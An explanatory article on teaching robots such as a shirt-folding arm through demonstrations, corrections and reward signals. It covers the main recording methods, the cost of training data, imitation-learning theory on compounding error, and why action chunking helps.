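# Training robots and other embodied agents with a human teacher: methods and limits

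## What a human trainer supplies and what it replaces

An embodied agent is a computer system that senses and changes the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. Engineers can write the rules for its movements by hand, but this works badly for tasks like folding laundry, where every garment lands differently, so they often have the agent learn instead. Learning requires a training signal that indicates what the agent should have done or how well it did. A human trainer can supply this signal by showing the agent how to do the task, taking over when it goes wrong, or judging the result. The signal can also come from a reward that the agent's software computes or from patterns in unlabelled sensor recordings.

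### A robot that folds a shirt

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a laundry-folding robot that the company Physical Intelligence trained. The robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. In one task, it has 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and place it on a stack in the corner of the table.

The agent here is the robot together with its control software. At each time step, the software receives an observation made up of images from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist) and the current positions of the joints and grippers. It then outputs an action made up of 14 numbers, one target for each of the 12 joints and two grippers. The arms carry out 50 actions a second, so an attempt that uses the full 200 seconds has 10,000 time steps and 140,000 commanded values.

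The policy is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, and π(a | o) is the probability that it picks action a after observation o. This robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one attempt. If every time step counts as a decision, H is 10,000 for the shirt. In practice the network predicts a short sequence of actions at once, so it makes fewer separate decisions, but the training signal still has to account for all 10,000 steps of movement.

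A reward is a number assigned to each time step, and the aim is to maximize its sum over the attempt. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected sum as J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], averaged over chance events in both the policy and the world. For the shirt, Amin and colleagues set the reward to −1 at every step before the last. The reward at the last step is 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. A shirt folded in 120 seconds scores about −6,000, one folded in 180 seconds scores about −9,000, and failures score lower still.

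### Three sources of a training signal

Suppose a trainer drives the two arms through a fold by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. This produces a demonstration, a recording that pairs each observation with the action the trainer chose. A policy can then learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the trainer's action as the right answer. This method requires time from a person who can do the task through the controls, but it gives the learner a target for each of its 14 outputs at every step, so the learner does not have to discover folding by chance.

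A demonstration doesn't include the reward. In the formal setting of Foster and colleagues, the learner never observes it, and the trainer's policy can be any policy, good or bad. If the trainer tugs pointlessly at a sleeve while folding a shirt, the learner is trained to copy the tug as much as the fold, because the recording doesn't mark which movements mattered. Amin and colleagues conclude that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. That may be slightly too strong, since a policy that averages out many people's slips could be steadier than any one of those people, but a recording of slow folding doesn't show how to fold fast.

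Judging an attempt is easier for the trainer than demonstrating the task. Knox and Stone (2008), whose *TAMER* system lets people train software by signalling approval or disapproval, point out that people can often recognise good performance in a task they could not perform themselves. But a judgement gives the learner less detail than a demonstration. A single verdict on a whole attempt does not show which of up to 10,000 actions spoiled the shirt. A correction, where the trainer takes over partway, is as detailed as a demonstration and also covers a situation that the learner itself brought about, which an ordinary demonstration does not.

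An internal reward is one that the agent or its training system computes, with no person judging each attempt. It is the classic signal for reinforcement learning, which Sutton's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* defines as trial and error with only delayed evaluative feedback. The agent tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Nobody has to know how to do the task, but somebody has to define success in a form that a machine can measure. The agent must also succeed now and then for the score to be informative. An untrained policy that moves two arms at random will almost never fold a shirt, so all its attempts score as failures and it has almost nothing to learn from.

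In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) contrast a coded reward with human feedback. In chess, their example, a typical coded reward is zero for every move until the game ends. A human observer can judge a move immediately by its likely consequences, but also gets bored, makes mistakes and may accept low standards. Knox and Stone describe the coded reward as flawless by definition, because it determines which behaviour is optimal.

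That holds only if the reward is right. The rules of chess determine who has won, but for laundry an engineer must write a program that determines from camera images whether a garment is properly folded. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, a condition that their starting policy often failed. A program that checked only the folded shirt's outline would have accepted those failures, so the agent would not have learned to correct them. Foster and colleagues cite this difficulty as a main reason for using imitation, since in many domains it is simple to demonstrate the behaviour but hard to design a reward that produces it.

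The shirt robot relies on external supervision, although its reward comes from a formula and it improves by reinforcement learning. The formula depends on whether the attempt succeeded, which a person judges, while the software only counts steps. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people for reward labels, for interventions and for resetting the scene between attempts. The network that later estimates, step by step, how close the robot is to finishing is also trained on targets derived from those labels. With an internal reward, another thousand attempts would take more robot time, but here they also require a thousand human judgements.

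Self-supervision takes its targets from the data itself. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that one passage of text yields many training examples for a language model, because the model can predict the continuation from any point in it. A robot's network can similarly be trained to predict the next camera frame from the frames so far and the action just taken. This requires recordings and computing power but no labels, and the network could learn a good deal from it about how cloth slides and creases. It could not learn that anyone wants a shirt folded, because a recording in which the shirt falls on the floor is just as useful for training prediction as one in which it ends up on the stack.

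Self-supervision and human teaching are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a robot model on 100,000 hours of movement that people recorded with handheld grippers instead of robots. Manual labelling was infeasible at that scale, so another AI model described what happens in each clip. Xiaomi still needed people to make the movements, and it needed over 7,200 hours of real-robot data for a later training stage.

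### Why a body makes teaching harder

Someone who labels photographs for an image classifier can work through them in any order, and each label stays correct whatever the classifier guesses. But a robot's actions change what it observes next. If the left gripper closes two centimetres short of the sleeve, the next image shows a bunched sleeve where the demonstrations showed a lifted one. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the image after that even less like the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues note that researchers have widely observed this process, called compounding error, in practice, although theorists dispute how fast the damage must grow with the length of the task. Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also observe in *FineART* that one missed step can be enough to make a multi-step task fail.

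Robot actions are also hard to write down. Unlike typing "shirt" to label a photograph, nobody can look at an image and write out 14 joint and gripper targets, let alone 50 times a second. The trainer has to produce these numbers by moving something, so demonstrations need special equipment.

Fast control also makes a trainer's judgements harder to use. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used two buttons, worth +1 and −1, to teach a wheeled robot to move relative to an object. Their software assumed that each press referred to something the robot had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. This was workable because each of the robot's four actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. On the shirt robot, the same 0.6-second window would cover 30 different actions.

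Practice on physical robots also takes a lot of time. For each round of improvement on the shirt task, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots. If every attempt ran the full 200 seconds, that would be nearly 17 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to put the shirts back in the basket. Knox and Stone mention that extensive practice wears out the robot too. Makers of language models could draw on existing text, and Potter cites an estimate of some 300 trillion usable tokens (word fragments), but finds no comparable public stock of robot data. Teleoperation could build one, but it occupies a robot and a person for every hour recorded, and by Potter's understanding only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

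### From the child machine to the shirt robot

The idea of teaching a machine is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. The teacher would educate it partly through punishment signals, which make the preceding events less likely to recur, and reward signals, which make them more likely to recur. Turing thought these signals were too narrow a channel to suffice alone and wanted the teacher to use language as well.

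In 1989, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* reported that a small neural network had driven a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau trained that version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each with a calculated steering direction. In the follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learned from a person's steering in about five minutes. Learning from a person introduced a new problem, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows how to get back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software, as if the van had strayed, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

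In the 2000s several groups returned to methods like Turing's rewards and punishments. Knox and Stone's 2008 paper describes attempts to train a robot dog with a clicker, as animal trainers do, and to let users of an online text world reward a software character. Knox and Stone's own trainers taught a program to play Tetris, and the wheeled robot with two buttons followed in 2013. Today's vision-language-action models draw more on Pomerleau's line of work but use far larger networks. *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, an autumn 2026 overview from Construction Physics, lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use them. It describes robot AI's abilities as still very limited but notes that this could change quickly.

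The shirt robot draws on nearly everything in this history. Its developers started with a model pretrained on images and text, then trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. For the target tasks, they added more demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, which people judged and sometimes interrupted to correct. Another team could use more teaching and less practice, or the reverse. To choose well, it would need to know which parts of an internal reward and of self-supervision a trainer can replace, how many hours of human work that would take, and how much human error it would introduce.

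## Recording demonstrations

A recording of someone pouring coffee could include camera images, the angles of the arm's joints, the force on the pot's handle and the pattern of pressure at the fingertips. Most recording methods capture only some of these. If the trainer performs the task through the robot, the recording contains actions the robot can repeat. People can record far more easily without a robot, even in their own kitchens, but software must then work out how a robot could get the same result.

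### Recording on the robot

The most direct method, kinesthetic teaching, is to take hold of the robot's arm and move it through the task. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, the system logs the joint positions, the gripper's position and the gripper commands. The recording needs no conversion because the robot itself made the movement. The trainer feels any resistance through the arm, but the recording includes that force only if the robot has sensors for it. The method is physically demanding and difficult to use with heavy or mobile robots. In a newer variant, motors cancel the arm's weight and the trainer steers it by a handle. The trainer's hand may then appear in the training images, although it won't be there when the robot works alone.

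In teleoperation, the operator often moves a light "leader" arm, and the robot's "follower" arm copies it joint by joint. *TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) packs such a system into a 30 kg suitcase, with two leaders, two seven-joint robot arms and three cameras. Fifty times a second, the software saves an observation (the images and the robot's joint positions, speeds and motor effort) and an action (the joint commands). The commanded and actual positions differ when the arm presses against something it can't move, so the recording also contains indirect information about force.

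Ten people who had never teleoperated a robot watched a three-minute video and then made ten attempts at each of two tasks. All of them managed to pass toy fruit from one arm to the other and into a basket, many on the first attempt. Cracking a toy egg took more practice because it needs finer control of force.

Operators can also use virtual-reality controllers, joysticks or phones. These generally track the operator's hand, so software must calculate the joint angles that put the gripper in the matching position, a step called inverse kinematics. One controller can work with many robots, but Ye and colleagues warn that indirect control can add delay and reduce precision.

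Operators often lack touch feedback. Myers and colleagues compare 13 recording systems and report that ALOHA, which uses leader and follower arms, provides no feedback from the gripper. Potter cites the lack of touch feedback as one reason teleoperation may not produce good data on dexterous work.

### Giving operators a sense of touch

People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard, drop things and rely more on sight. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) argue in *The Missing Touch* that teleoperation has a similar effect on operators, and that policies then learn the operators' wasted motion. They tested this with a leader and follower that could move only up and down and back and forth. A soft sensor served as the robot's finger, and a pad under the operator's fingertip reproduced the pattern of contact by inflating any of 32 small domes. Motors passed the overall force back to the operator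 in every trial, so the experiment measured the effect of adding touch to force feedback.

The researchers compared four settings: no touch feedback, the whole pad inflating at any contact, its upper and lower halves inflating separately, and all 32 domes inflating independently. Twelve people pressed one of two buttons 1 cm apart, and another ten rolled a peg forward to a stop and back again. Each person made 48 attempts, 12 per setting, without seeing the robot. Everyone had first done the task blindfolded with a bare finger strapped to the follower, so the researchers could compare each teleoperated path with a natural one.

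With all 32 domes, people took 46% less time on the button task than with no touch feedback, and their paths deviated 77% less from the natural ones. For the peg, the reductions were 33% and 28%. The demonstrations also became more alike, both within one person's attempts and across everyone's. On the buttons, though, 32 domes did little better than two halves, perhaps because a small button inflated only a few of them. On the peg, inflating the whole pad made no significant difference, since operators could already feel the same push through the motors.

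Kota and colleagues then trained two copies of π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, to roll the peg forward. One learned from the demonstrations with no touch feedback and the other from those with all 32 domes. Both policies received images from the touch sensor, so only the demonstrations differed. They ran each policy until it had succeeded 12 times. This took 19 attempts for the policy trained on demonstrations without touch feedback and 13 for the other, whose successful runs were also 29% faster and deviated 31% less from human movement.

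One failure against seven is weak evidence of better reliability, since two equally reliable policies would produce a gap that large in this direction about 6% of the time. The statistical evidence for the differences in speed and movement is much stronger, but it comes from only one policy per condition on a very simple robot. A two-armed robot folding cloth might gain much less or much more.

### Recording without the robot

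A trainer can record demonstrations with a handheld copy of the robot's gripper. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Stanford researchers published in 2024. It carries a camera and a motion sensor, and software uses their data to estimate the gripper's path. It also records how far the jaws are open. Each action describes where the gripper should go relative to where it is now. The robot's software adds that displacement to the current position of the robot's gripper, then uses inverse kinematics to find the joint angles.

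Such a recording contains no joint positions or motor behaviour, and contact forces only if the designers add sensors for them. The position estimate can also fail when something blocks the camera or the hand moves fast. Since no robot is present, a trainer may reach in a way that the robot's arm can't follow, and people might not notice until they try the movement on the robot.

Gloves record the positions of individual fingers and sometimes pressure. Their soft pressure sensors respond to the bending of the hand as well as to contact, so a light touch may register late or not at all. Software also has to map the human hand onto a robot hand with different proportions and joints. An exoskeleton, a rigid frame around the trainer's hand or arm, can make this mapping easier by preventing movements that the robot couldn't make. DexUMI, one of the systems that Ye and colleagues describe, also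 edits the images to show the robot's hand in place of the human one. But a researcher quoted in Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand* thinks exoskeletons are often too stiff or heavy for fine finger movements.

First-person video needs only a camera on the head, chest or wrist. It shows the objects and visible hand movements, but it contains no robot actions. Software estimates the positions of the wrist and finger joints in each frame, then calculates how the robot could put its own hand in a corresponding place. Both steps introduce errors. Hands hide the things they hold, and a path that is geometrically possible may still fail when the robot makes contact. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers also ask for wrist footage because a head camera can miss the exact moment when a hand touches an object.

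Video doesn't record pressure, though software can try to infer it. Ye and colleagues describe EgoTac, a model that estimates contact force from first-person video with an average error below 0.06 newtons on data similar to its training data. Even without good force data, video can be useful for pretraining. 易 (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 with more than 400,000 hours of video, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

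### What an hour costs

Fernando Flores, a robot operator interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same coffee. After each pour he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. His employer, the San Francisco company Encord, charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, from the newsletter insidecm, puts the going rate in China much lower, at 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150), and suggests that some sellers may be losing money.

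Much of the expense comes from trainers working many more hours than they produce in usable data. *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (Emirates247, 2026) describes a state-funded centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots. The centre produces about 100 hours of usable data a day, so if all 70 trainers work a full shift, each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of their labour. Other employees then label the footage every few seconds. The centre also bought dozens of robots at 350,000 yuan each.

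Recording without a robot looks far cheaper. People who collect data with handheld grippers in China earn around 20 yuan an hour, according to The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. For first-person video, Yang reports hourly wages of $5 to $20, depending on the region, in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Pay can fall outside that range, as it does for a gig worker in the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026), who gets $80 for two hours of chores. A Chinese seamstress whom 易 interviewed gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera at her sewing machine.

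But companies throw away much of this footage. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways hires contractors to film themselves, told Yang that only about half of what they submit is usable. Albert Causo, head of the Singapore company Hand Plus Robotics, says in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that five minutes or less of each hour is usable. The two men probably mean different things by "usable". Causo complains that video mostly helps a robot find an object, approach it and check the result, and even clear footage can show nothing more than that.

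An anonymous industry expert told Chen that an hour of raw video costs about 100 yuan to collect, and an hour of usable video 500 to 700 yuan. If that's right, usable video costs about as much as robot data at China's going rate, so its advantage is variety rather than price. However, 易 reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so either its sellers are losing money too or they have a looser standard for usable data.

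Workers bear part of the cost of rejected footage. The Chinese data company Mifeng pays a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour and charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment, so a worker needs one or two valid hours a day to cover the rent.

The work is also tiring, and the fatigue can affect the data. In a first-hand account in Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work*, a reporter took a job repeating household movements while wearing muscle and pressure sensors. To earn the daily 180 yuan, the reporter had to produce 155 valid two-minute records, which is over five hours of continuous repetition. This included squeezing a toothpaste tube 240 times and lifting a water bottle 1,200 times.

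After three or four hours the reporter's movements grew sloppy and the thumb sensor slipped out of place, yet the software still rated the signal as good. A neighbour whose finger sensor had fallen off stayed in the top three for output. The software evidently checked for a clean signal but not for the right movement. A policy trained on those records would learn from movements that don't match their labels.

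### Choosing a method

For precise contact work, such as plugging a cable into a socket, guiding the arm by hand or teleoperating it with a matching leader arm usually works best, preferably with force and touch feedback. The recording then reflects what happens when this particular robot pushes against something. Handheld grippers and video are better for recording in many different places and with many different objects, because people can use them anywhere. If the robot also has a simple gripper, handheld grippers are the safer of the two because they record the gripper's path and opening directly.

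Many teams will want both kinds of data. PrimeBot, a household-robot project in the survey by Ye and colleagues, combined 532 hours of teleoperation with about 1,000 hours from handheld grippers. Portable teleoperation is another compromise. Myers and colleagues recorded 1,238 demonstrations in 22 places with their suitcase teleoperation system, which an expert can set up in about 200 seconds.

Whichever recording method a team chooses, behaviour cloning treats every saved action as the right answer to the saved observation, so the policy also learns faults in the recording. If images reach the computer a tenth of a second late, software recording 50 steps a second pairs each action with a view from five steps earlier, and the policy learns to close the gripper before it reaches the handle. If the software drops frames and joins up the rest, the arm appears to jump, and the policy learns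 to make a movement in one step that took the operator several. An operator who hesitates for two seconds before grasping the pot adds 100 examples in which the right answer is to stay still. A policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long it has waited, so it may get stuck there.

Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. Ye and colleagues screened 10,208 hours of real and simulated robot recordings for problems such as sudden jumps and joint angles that didn't match the gripper's position. They flagged 135 hours, or 1.3%. But none of their four main checks compares the images with the arm's movement. The check that compares commands with movement allows for an offset of up to 15 frames and skips stretches where the arm is still, so a steady delay or a long pause could go undetected.

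Operators can also remove too much. One operator, Flores, deletes the recording whenever he spills coffee, because clients typically don't want mistakes. This keeps the policy from copying the spill, but also leaves it with no example of how to rescue a pour that has started to go wrong.

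## Training a policy by imitation and limiting its errors

The main weakness of behaviour cloning is compounding error. Theorists disagree less about how much damage it does than their main results suggest, and engineers have found several ways to limit it.

### The behaviour-cloning objective

A training program pools the time steps of all the demonstrations and looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable:

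π̂ = arg max Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of an observation oₜ and the trainer's action aₜ, and π̂ is the policy that training returns. A step where the policy gives the trainer's action a probability of 0.9 adds −0.1 to the sum, while a probability of 0.001 adds −6.9. A policy is therefore penalized most for giving a very low probability to something the trainer did. The negative of this sum is the log loss.

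Robot actions are usually continuous numbers, such as joint angles, and the simplest policies output a single action instead of a probability distribution over actions. Training then minimizes the squared distance to the trainer's action, Σ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖². *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) calls these regression policies. Minimizing squared distance is equivalent to minimizing the log loss if the trainer's actions scatter around the policy's output in a bell curve of fixed width. If they don't, the policy can learn a bad action, because squared distance is smallest at the average of the trainer's actions. When half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the average is a path straight through the cup.

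Both losses cover only observations from the demonstrations. They put no direct constraint on what the policy does two centimetres to one side.

### How one mistake can spoil an attempt

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much reward a learner could lose because of this gap. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short version of the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They assume that the trainer always takes the same action in a given state, that every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the trainer visits.

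Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the trainer would have done, so it is still in familiar territory and ε still applies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). After that there is no guarantee at all, so in the worst case the learner loses the reward for that step and every later one, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Summing over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

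J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ εH(H + 1)/2

where π* is the trainer's policy. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. If ε is only an average and the mistakes cluster early in the attempt, the bound rises to εH², which is the usual form.

If a learner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps and cannot recover from one, it loses an average of about 4.9 steps' worth of reward. About 90% of attempts contain no mistake and lose nothing, while the rest lose about 51 steps' worth each. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.1 steps' worth.

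The learner does much worse on longer tasks. With the same error rate and no way to recover from an error, it loses about 368 steps of a 1,000-step task and about 9,000 of a 10,000-step task. The shirt-folding robot's attempts can last 10,000 time steps, yet it does fold shirts, so either its policy errs far less often or, more plausibly, it can undo most of its mistakes.

Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter:

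μ = max [Q(x, π*(x)) − Q(x, a)]

Here Q(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state x and letting the trainer's policy continue from there. The maximum covers all states, actions and time steps, so μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the expected reward if the trainer takes over afterwards. Bunching up a sleeve might add a few seconds of smoothing, while knocking the finished stack onto the floor, out of the arms' reach, would make the whole attempt fail.

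A small μ is not enough to limit the errors of behaviour cloning, because μ describes how well the trainer would recover, and the demonstrations may never show the learner how to do so. In methods such as DAgger, the trainer gives the right action for states the learner has reached, which can bring the bound down to the order of μεH.

### How fast the loss has to grow

Rajaraman and colleagues show that in one setting, no better algorithm or proof could remove the quadratic growth in H. They consider a learner that keeps a table of actions, with separate entries for each state. With |S| states and N demonstrations, every learning method loses on the order of |S|H²/N on some task, even if it can query the trainer while it acts. This is because some states never come up during training. In those states the learner knows neither what the trainer would do nor where each action leads, and the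 proof constructs a task in which a wrong guess is ruinous. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate. Knowing the dynamics, for instance from an accurate simulator, improves it to |S|H^(3/2)/N.

Foster and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that if the trainer always acts the same way in the same state, behaviour cloning with the log loss falls short of the trainer's total reward by at most on the order of H·log|Π|/n, where H is the horizon, n is the number of demonstrations and Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from. This bound grows only linearly with H. If the total reward for an attempt has a fixed range, as when the robot earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, H drops out of the bound. The proof uses the log loss summed over a whole demonstration to limit the chance that the learner departs from the trainer anywhere in an attempt. Older analyses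 instead bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by the horizon.

These two results are compatible because log|Π| can depend on the horizon. With 1,000 candidate rules, log|Π| is 6.9 if the learner uses one rule throughout, but 691 if it can choose a different rule at each of 100 steps, since there are then 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations. This adds another factor of H, which brings back the quadratic rate. A neural network normally uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns about gripping cloth at step 50 also applies at step 5,000. Foster and colleagues trained such networks on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the performance gap between them and the trainer did not widen with the horizon.

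They also prove that querying the trainer during practice need not help, unless one assumes more about the set of policies. They think the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture the benefits that practitioners see, so they do not conclude that such queries are useless on real robots. They show that a trainer who acts partly at random can bring the quadratic rate back, though a condition similar to recoverability removes it again. Human trainers vary in how they act, so the most favourable version of the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

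A bigger obstacle for robotics is that these proofs require the learner to match the trainer's action exactly most of the time. This is reasonable for moves in a board game, but not for continuous actions such as joint angles. A policy that outputs an angle of 0.5131 where the trainer chose 0.5130 has made a mistake by this standard, and it will make one at nearly every step. For continuous actions, whether tiny deviations shrink or grow matters more than whether they occur.

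*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic learner exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens even though the trainer's policy is also smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody reacts to it and when the trainer does. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps.

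The learner's own reactions make its errors build up. The proof uses two possible systems, each with a trainer whose reactions stabilize it but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner would not be imitating the trainer. In a simulation of one such system, a policy that sent no commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end, because its errors never built up.

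The analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues fits robots best because robots have continuous actions and networks with shared parameters. However, it describes a worst case built from specially designed systems, and the actual error depends heavily on the type of control. On many arms, the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this controller makes the arm stable with respect to the targets. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the arm reaches its targets almost exactly, the worst-case loss falls back to the order of εH². A legged robot that topples without constant balancing does not get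 this stability from a low-level position controller. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

A different type of policy can avoid the worst case in these proofs if the system is stable, but for unstable systems the demonstrations have to cover more of the space around the trainer's usual path.

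### Committing to several actions at once

The most common change to the policy is to have it predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, from one observation. The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk before it uses a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues find that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 works this way. According to *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026), most policies carry out only the first part of each chunk, then discard the rest and predict again. Chunks spread the delay of running a large network over many movements, but Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that the robot can go 0.5 to 1 second without new observations.

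Ignoring the cameras for half a second sounds like an odd way to reduce errors. Zhang and colleagues explain it through stability. Compare two runs of the same system that start in states x₁ and x₁′ and receive actions u and u′. The system is stable in their sense if

‖xₜ − xₜ′‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1)‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k)‖uₖ − uₖ′‖

for some constant C and some ρ below 1, where the sum covers the steps k before t. In words, the effect of a different start or a different action fades by a factor of ρ at every step. While the robot carries out a chunk, it can't overreact to its own deviation, so the deviation has time to fade. Suppose that each new prediction could multiply the deviation by 5 and that the system shrinks it by 10% a step. After 16 steps, 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.93, so the deviation no longer grows from one chunk to the next.

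One theorem shows that if the system is stable and the action chunks are long enough, the error over a whole attempt is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the attempt. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The robot must carry out these long chunks, because predicting them does not by itself limit the error.

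To test this, Zhang and colleagues used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. The trainer was a trained policy that always acted the same way in a given state, and the learner received the full state of the simulation, so neither inconsistent demonstrations nor hidden information could explain the results. With 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while the length of the predicted chunk mattered much less. On a simulated running robot with unstable dynamics, chunking severely hurt performance, as the theory predicts.

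How well real tasks meet the stability condition is less clear. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error, about as large as the policies' typical mistakes, to one action at many points in demonstrations of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. Over the next 24 steps, the resulting deviation clearly grew for 3% to 31% of the starting points, depending on the task, and clearly shrank for at most 5.5% in any task. For the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Over the first 8 steps, the deviation grew for 40% to 85% of the starting points, so most of the growth happens early and then levels off.

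Having the policy make a new prediction at every step seldom shrank the deviation either. These measurements are evidence against the idea that errors in a manipulation task shrink on their own while a chunk runs. But the deviation levelled off instead of growing exponentially, as it would in the worst case. Goyal injected only one error at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors from successive chunks add up.

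### Other reasons why chunks help

Two papers from August 2026 emphasize human memory and timing more. In one, Zeng and colleagues argue that chunks mainly compensate for a policy's short memory, which can leave it stuck where the trainer paused, for instance to check the grip on a drawer handle. A chunk can contain the rest of the pause and the start of the pull, so the policy doesn't have to choose between waiting and moving at every step.

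The researchers tested the idea on a simulated task of attaching a leg to a table, using a memoryless scripted trainer, whose actions depended only on what the policy could also observe. Policies trained on 200 or more of these demonstrations did best when they predicted a new action at every step. The researchers then changed the script to include hidden waits of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements. With these changes, chunks of intermediate length worked best, as they did with human demonstrations. Policies that used very short chunks tended to hover over the leg, repeatedly aligning without grasping it. The same difference between human and memoryless trainers appeared on three other simulated tasks.

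This seems to contradict the Tool Hang experiment, where chunks helped even though the trainer had no hidden memory. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. When Zeng and colleagues cut their data to 100 demonstrations, the same number as in that experiment, chunks of four steps began to work best even with the memoryless trainer. With so few demonstrations, the policy soon reaches unfamiliar states, and compounding error matters more. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that Zhang's trainer, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, became less predictable once the failed attempts were filtered out.

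Lazzati and colleagues offer another possible explanation for why chunks help. When a robot carries out the tenth action of a chunk, it is using an observation from nine steps earlier. That older observation may help because the robot had drifted less when it was recorded. They prove that in a smooth deterministic system, the worst-case error of a policy without chunks can grow as fast as 2^H over H steps. With chunks of k steps, the growth is at most (k + 1)^(H/k), and the same bound holds for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old. For 100 steps and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. No robot arm could physically drift that far, so these factors are useful only for comparing how fast errors can build up.

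The comparison of these methods used two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The "random delay" policy in the table picks the age of the observation at random for each action.

| Success rate (%) | No chunks | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
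| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay is enough on Libero but not on Tool Hang, where a random delay recovers most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Each action in the training data serves as a target for several observations of different ages, so the network learns several ways to predict it. Training an ensemble of separate networks raised success on Tool Hang further, from 75.2% to 87.6%. The random delay also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method.

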